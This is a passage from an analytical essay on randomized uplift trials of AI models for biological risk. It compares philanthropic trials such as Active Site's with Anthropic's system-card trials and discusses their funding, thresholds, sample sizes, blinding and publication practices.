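Righetti's comparison is a little unfair to benchmarks, because a test on which models have beaten individual experts can still be useful in other ways, such as comparing models with teams. Trial results also become outdated. Active Site's $1.9 million trial measured models from mid-2025, though its finding about how beginners perform without AI should stay relevant for longer.

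### Is the shortage money or people?

According to Righetti, the main obstacle to more trials is a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can organise them. Active Site's trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. Righetti thinks a team could work faster now that it has done this once, but expects new problems, such as how to search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice from a model.

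Righetti proposes building permanent teams that can run trial after trial. AI companies could pay for the trials through a shared fund, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Righetti was a senior author of the trial, and the essay encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. Still, the costs support part of the argument, because a funder that could spend $25 million on benchmarks could have afforded several large trials if it had wanted them and found teams able to run them.

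However, skilled staff also cost money. METR's fundraising post, by elizabethbarnes, says that its main constraint is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits its hiring because AI companies pay so much. More money would therefore relieve some of the staff shortage, although it could not quickly produce people who have run a laboratory trial. Shortages of money and of staff call for different kinds of grant. A grant for one trial pays a team until the trial ends, whereas long-term support lets the team stay together and use what it learned on the next one.

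### A trial every six months

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, and eventually more often, to check the faster tests that developers would keep using on every new model.

The proposal acknowledges that trials can't keep up with releases. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory. At that rate, about 13 would come out in the six months between the start of one trial and the next. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not if the possible harm is too great.

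Publication delays make the problem worse. Active Site's results came out nearly eight months after its trial began. If trials started every six months and took as long to publish, the latest results would always describe models that had been available for at least eight months, and sometimes fourteen. Publishing three months after the start would cut those figures to three and nine months. Faster publication would help about as much as running trials more often, and would probably cost less.

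Researchers would also need several trials before the faster tests could fill the gaps reliably. One trial measures how much people gained from models with a particular set of benchmark scores. A second would show whether the gain rose with the scores. At least a third would be needed to check a prediction based on the first two. Under Righetti's schedule, the third trial would start a year after the first, and the first check would have to wait until it was run and published.

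Staffing looks manageable by comparison. If each trial occupied four people for a year and a new one began every six months, eight people could lead them, not counting the staff who supervise participants and assess their work.

So far nobody has repeated such a trial every six months. If Active Site's trial had been the first in such a series, the second would have begun in December 2025 and, taking as long as the first, produced results by August 2026.

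### Later calls for proposals

Trials with people were a minor part of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which closed that April. Benchmarks were eligible only if they tested AI agents. Human studies appeared in a list of ways to find out whether test results were misleading, where Open Philanthropy invited "policy and/or planning work toward" randomized trials and uplift studies with novices. It also sought standards and best practices for uplift studies. Read literally, the call offered money for preparing trials and improving their methods, but did not make clear whether Open Philanthropy would pay for the trials themselves.

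The funder's staff influenced the trials beyond making grants. Righetti gave advice on the 2025 call, worked at Open Philanthropy when it was published, and then helped lead Active Site's trial. Cotra announced the 2023 calls, commented on METR's first developer trial, and now works at METR.

In a later call, on biosecurity, Coefficient Giving comes closer to asking for a trial. It seeks evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action" if they find a danger. One hypothetical example is a test of whether AI can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens, similar to the recent studies of novices. Coefficient Giving calls this a "rule-in" evaluation, meaning a high score would be strong evidence of a real danger. Many earlier tests could only rule danger out, when models did badly.

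Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. Such studies could be much more expensive as well as harder to run. If a trial used 300 experts and each worked for 80 hours, the limit in RAND's exercise, at the $150 an hour that METR first paid its developers, their pay would come to

300 × 80 × $150 = $3.6 million.

That is nearly twice the entire cost of Active Site's trial, before anyone has designed a task or equipped a laboratory.

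## Whether independently funded trials are more credible than developers' own

AI developers run many of the trials most relevant to deciding whether to release a new model. They report the results in system cards, documents that describe how a company tested its model. Readers often trust these trials less than ones that philanthropists fund, because the company sells the product it is testing.

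Anthropic has published the most trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scorecard credited only Anthropic with one, though Meta may have deserved credit too. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 reportedly mentions a trial with novices but gives no results, so readers can't use it as evidence either way.

### Anthropic's novice trial

For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The results appear in Anthropic's system card for the model:

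| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out significant added risk, and released the model with the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It released Sonnet 4 without them. Other tests also influenced the decision, including interviews in which biosecurity specialists probed the model.

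That caution was justified, because the trial was too small to show whether the true ratio for Opus 4 was above or below 2.8, though it could show that Opus 4 improved people's plans. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, and it is wider if they are standard errors. The upper mark of 5 was also badly chosen, because no model could have reached it. With a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

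Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic said written plans were a much weaker guide to real-world risk than the threshold implied, because an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) starts from the ASL-3 decision and examines whether company tests can show how much a model would help an amateur.

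### Trials with doctoral-level biologists

Anthropic also tests whether its models help trained biologists. In a trial designed by Deloitte, participants with doctoral-level expertise write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. Graders score each procedure from 0 to 1 and check it for 18 critical errors, any of which would make it fail.

| Model | People with the model | People without it | Average score with the model | Average critical errors with the model |
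|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 0.64 | 4.3 |

People using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had committed beforehand to treating a ratio above 2 as an important sign of growing capability. The published figures imply a control average of about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the AI group fell roughly 0.01 short of double that. With 21 participants, that difference is far too small to be meaningful. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.

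The published figures for this trial later changed. In the system card for Opus 4.6, the average score with Opus 4.5 is 0.61 instead of 0.668, and the average number of critical errors is 5.6 instead of 5.8. Graders may have marked the procedures again, but readers cannot check this.

The Mythos Preview scores are also uncertain, because Anthropic shows them only in a chart. One reading of the chart gives 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card, gives 0.27 for the control group, which would make the ratio about 2.4. It is therefore unclear from the chart whether Mythos Preview would have exceeded the old threshold of 2.

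Anthropic said that people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, but that nobody produced a complete procedure. It concluded that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. It kept its safeguards against known weapons, including programs that screen conversations as they happen.

### The changed threshold

For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had set a second mark, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors in the AI group. After consulting experts, it lowered this to 1.8 in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old mark but not the new one.

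Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. It had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that its marks were very conservative, since a single critical error would probably ruin the procedure. An average of 4.5 errors means that people fail a quarter of the 18 checks. If the errors were independent, the share of procedures without any would be

0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.6%.

With an average of 1.8 errors, the share of procedures with no critical errors would be 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%. Errors probably cluster in the weaker procedures, so both shares would be higher in practice. Anthropic would have taken notice under the old mark when almost no procedure could work, but under the new one it might not do so until about one in seven had no critical errors, which is rather late for a warning.

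Independent researchers might have made the same change. But Anthropic had a model to release, and it gave only the new figure in the Mythos Preview card. It could easily have reported the result against both the old and new marks, which would have let readers judge the change.

### Newer and smaller trials

Some of Anthropic's trials in 2026 tested creative work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with doctorates between an AI group and a control group and asked them to design novel biological work. The AI group scored about twice as high. Anthropic had said in advance that it was looking for both a significant difference and some participants who fully succeeded, but graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic decided against stronger safeguards but warned that its margin for ruling out the danger was narrowing.

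Another study gave all ten participants Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this an "uplift trial", but it had no control group, so Anthropic could compare the results only with those of earlier models.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported several more exercises in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a chemistry trial, seven people with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic considered its strongest evidence to be a harmless exercise on crop protection, which paired six biologists with experts in using LLMs. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three teams led by specialists, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

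If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but with six teams it could also have happened if specialists had an advantage. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show whether specialists would have won without it. Graders also estimated that the work would have taken about 72 working days without AI tools, compared with 16 hours with the model, but developers in METR's trial were badly wrong when they made a similar kind of estimate.

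Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold either, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. It still added safeguards, as it had with Opus 4. It released Fable 5 with new restrictions on advanced biology research and planned to give vetted researchers access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5.

### Do developers gain from reassuring results?

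A company can release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions if its trial finds little uplift. If this incentive strongly affected the measurements, company trials should find smaller effects than independent ones, but the biology trials show no clear sign of this. Anthropic's written-plan trials mostly found ratios of about 2 or more. In the independent screen-based study by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, while RAND's planning exercise and Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant effect. These studies used different models, people and tasks, so comparing them could miss a moderate bias, but the results do not support the idea that companies always find less uplift.

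An alarming result can also benefit a company by making its product look powerful and the company look responsible. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 4, its chief scientist told a reporter that the newest models might help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic was open about the risk, but the statement was also good publicity for a company that presents itself as careful.

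The incentive may affect how companies interpret results more than it affects the results themselves. For example, Anthropic's evidence on productivity relies on staff surveys instead of randomized trials. The company asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

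Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. It says that they either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher. Readers know about the follow-up only because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic had a reason to ask, since some of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent, but it describes no similar check on the other 11, some of whom might have changed their minds in the opposite direction.

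### Who decides what the public sees

Companies decide which trials to publish and how much to say about them. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published for commercial or security reasons. One practitioner complained that it was hard to know "what was actually done on an uplift study based on model cards". Model cards may omit basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

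Selective publication can mislead even if every published trial is honest. Suppose AI does help, and each trial has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. A company that ran four trials and published only null results would have a 94% chance of getting at least one to publish. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but without a public register of trials, outsiders could not tell if one had.

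Secrecy is sometimes justified. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results on weapons because they are sensitive, but says it shares its full assessment with its outside testers. Independent researchers also have to handle sensitive results, and Active Site needed an advisory board's approval before it could publish.

Laws and contracts may also limit companies' discretion. Paskov and colleagues note that New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. One person they interviewed said that a contract can guarantee outside researchers the right to publish. But whether a developer agrees to one may depend on how much it needs the researchers, and those who rely on it for access to a model have little power to insist.

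### Do independent funders have a stake?

A foundation that gives money because it fears AI may be more likely to fund research that confirms the danger, and researchers who want another grant may notice this. An alarming result also makes further trials seem more urgent, which benefits the organisations that run them.

The strongest evidence for this worry comes from early research on biological risk. In 2023, 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* found that policy papers, several from groups with philanthropic funding, relied on studies without control groups. This shows that independence from AI companies did not ensure good evidence, though it does not prove that funders wanted a particular answer.

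RAND's exercise drew similar suspicion before its results appeared. A critic pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million, and that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. The critic also objected that participants could not use printed books, while an LLM might have learned from textbooks, so the rules could have exaggerated the benefit of AI. RAND still found no significant effect and published the result, so any bias from its funding or design was not strong enough to produce an alarming finding.

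Later null results also count against the idea that funders get the answers they want. Active Site's trial, which the pandemic-prevention funder Sentinel Bio helped pay for, was published even though it found no significant benefit from AI. METR published its finding that AI slowed developers down, although many of its own researchers thought AI was advancing quickly.

These examples are limited evidence, because nobody can count the null results that funders or researchers never published. Active Site's trial is stronger evidence than a published null result alone, because the researchers registered it before it began. Outsiders would therefore have had a chance of noticing if the results had never appeared.

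Independence does not protect against ordinary mistakes either. Merali had philanthropic support and no AI product to sell, but overestimated AI's economy-wide benefit nearly threefold. Readers could find this error because Merali published the calculation.

### What outsiders need from developers

Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic's biologists used an early version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and the company published the results with the model's system card. Active Site published its results nearly six months after its participants finished. An independent trial of a released model may be more trustworthy but come too late to influence the decision to release it.

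Outside organisations can run trials before a model's release only if the developer gives them access. Some already test unreleased models, but without human participants. SecureBio, which has assessed several models before release, says it follows published principles for transparency and integrity in every assessment. These principles help readers judge its work, but SecureBio still needs the developers' cooperation.

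Another option is for the company to run the tests and let outsiders examine the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research and development, with access to non-public material from Anthropic. METR publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. In this case, confidential access did not prevent public criticism.

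The review did not cover biology. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's later decision on Mythos 5.1 were highly concerned that the company had disclosed no comparable independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. It had arranged outside reviews of some other risks. Based on the public evidence, the reviewers agreed with the decision, but most of that evidence was expert judgement they could not inspect.

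### The companies' part in Active Site's trial

Active Site was not completely independent of the developers whose models it tested. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for the trial, had one of the ten seats on its advisory board, and Sentinel Bio had another. Hong and colleagues also thank 15 employees of AI companies.

The funders' two seats on the ten-person board matter because the companies had an obvious interest in a null result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and they could not have outvoted the other eight members. The two funders on the board also had different interests, since Sentinel Bio would have had little reason to help AI companies play down a biological risk.

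The trial's random assignment and blind assessment protect against bias better than its mix of funders does. The researchers also wrote the analysis code before learning which group each participant was in. A company employee who wanted a null result would have struggled to get one by influencing the assessors. Influence over the choice of tasks is harder to rule out, and tasks that are too difficult leave little chance of detecting any benefit. But the researchers and outside forecasters had expected far more people to succeed, so the tasks were probably not made too hard on purpose.

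The overlap between philanthropic and developer-funded work goes in both directions. SecureBio, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, helped develop some of the virology tests in Anthropic's system cards. Its staff also helped with Active Site's trial and later worked with RAND on the reanalysis of why beginners failed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had funded longer-term studies of how laboratory skills affect biological risk, but did not name them. So few people can do this work that a trial with no connection to the companies or the main safety funders may be difficult to arrange.

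### What matters more than who paid

The table compares the main trials on features that readers can check more easily than anyone's motives.

| Trial | Registered in advance | Blinding | Sample | What outsiders can inspect | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Publicly | Assessors and analysts | 153 people | Statistical plan and analysis code | Advisory board, including two funders' representatives |
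| METR's developer trials | Unclear | None reported | 16 and 57 people | Task data from the second trial | METR |
| RAND's exercise | Unclear | Unclear | 12 main teams | Scores for each plan | RAND |
| OpenAI's 2024 study | No primary outcome named | Graders | 100 people | Summary results | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Not reported | Not reported | 8 to 10 people per group | Averages and a chart | Anthropic |
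| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Marks set in advance, according to Anthropic | Not reported | 21 people | Averages and a chart | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Not reported | Not reported | 18 people, excluding those with Opus 4.6 | Averages and a chart | Anthropic |

The independent trials are more credible overall, but not in every respect. OpenAI's graders did not know who had used AI, whereas the software developers in METR's trial knew when they were using it and timed their own work. METR partly made up for this by checking the developers' reports against screen recordings.

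A trial's credibility seems to depend most on whether outsiders can inspect the evidence. SecureBio and RAND used participants' notebooks to show that many of Active Site's beginners had worked with the wrong DNA, which changed the likely explanation for their failure. TFD used METR's data to estimate how much missing tasks might have hidden. Gary Marcus could challenge OpenAI's statistics because OpenAI had disclosed the uncorrected result in a footnote. Readers of the Mythos Preview trial, by contrast, can't agree even on the control group's average.

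A public commitment to the outcome and the threshold comes next. A dated public record would force a company to explain a change in threshold before the next result, rather than leave readers to find it by comparing system cards. It would also reveal unpublished trials. It would not have stopped Anthropic from changing its threshold for critical errors, and perhaps should not have, if the old one was poor.

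Sample size matters most when a result is close to a threshold. With 12 people in the AI group and 6 in the control group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about one and a half times the typical spread of scores. That may be enough to show that AI helps, but not to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2. Blind grading is especially important for written plans, where an expert's opinion determines the score, and less so when a machine counts living cells.

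The source of the money still matters, mainly because whoever pays often controls these other choices. Suppose a company paid for a publicly registered trial with 150 people, blinded graders and a contract allowing the researchers to publish whatever they found. That trial would deserve more trust than a foundation's trial of 18 people that reported only averages. Philanthropic funders could require the same of the trials they fund, and pay outside experts to examine any evidence too dangerous to publish.
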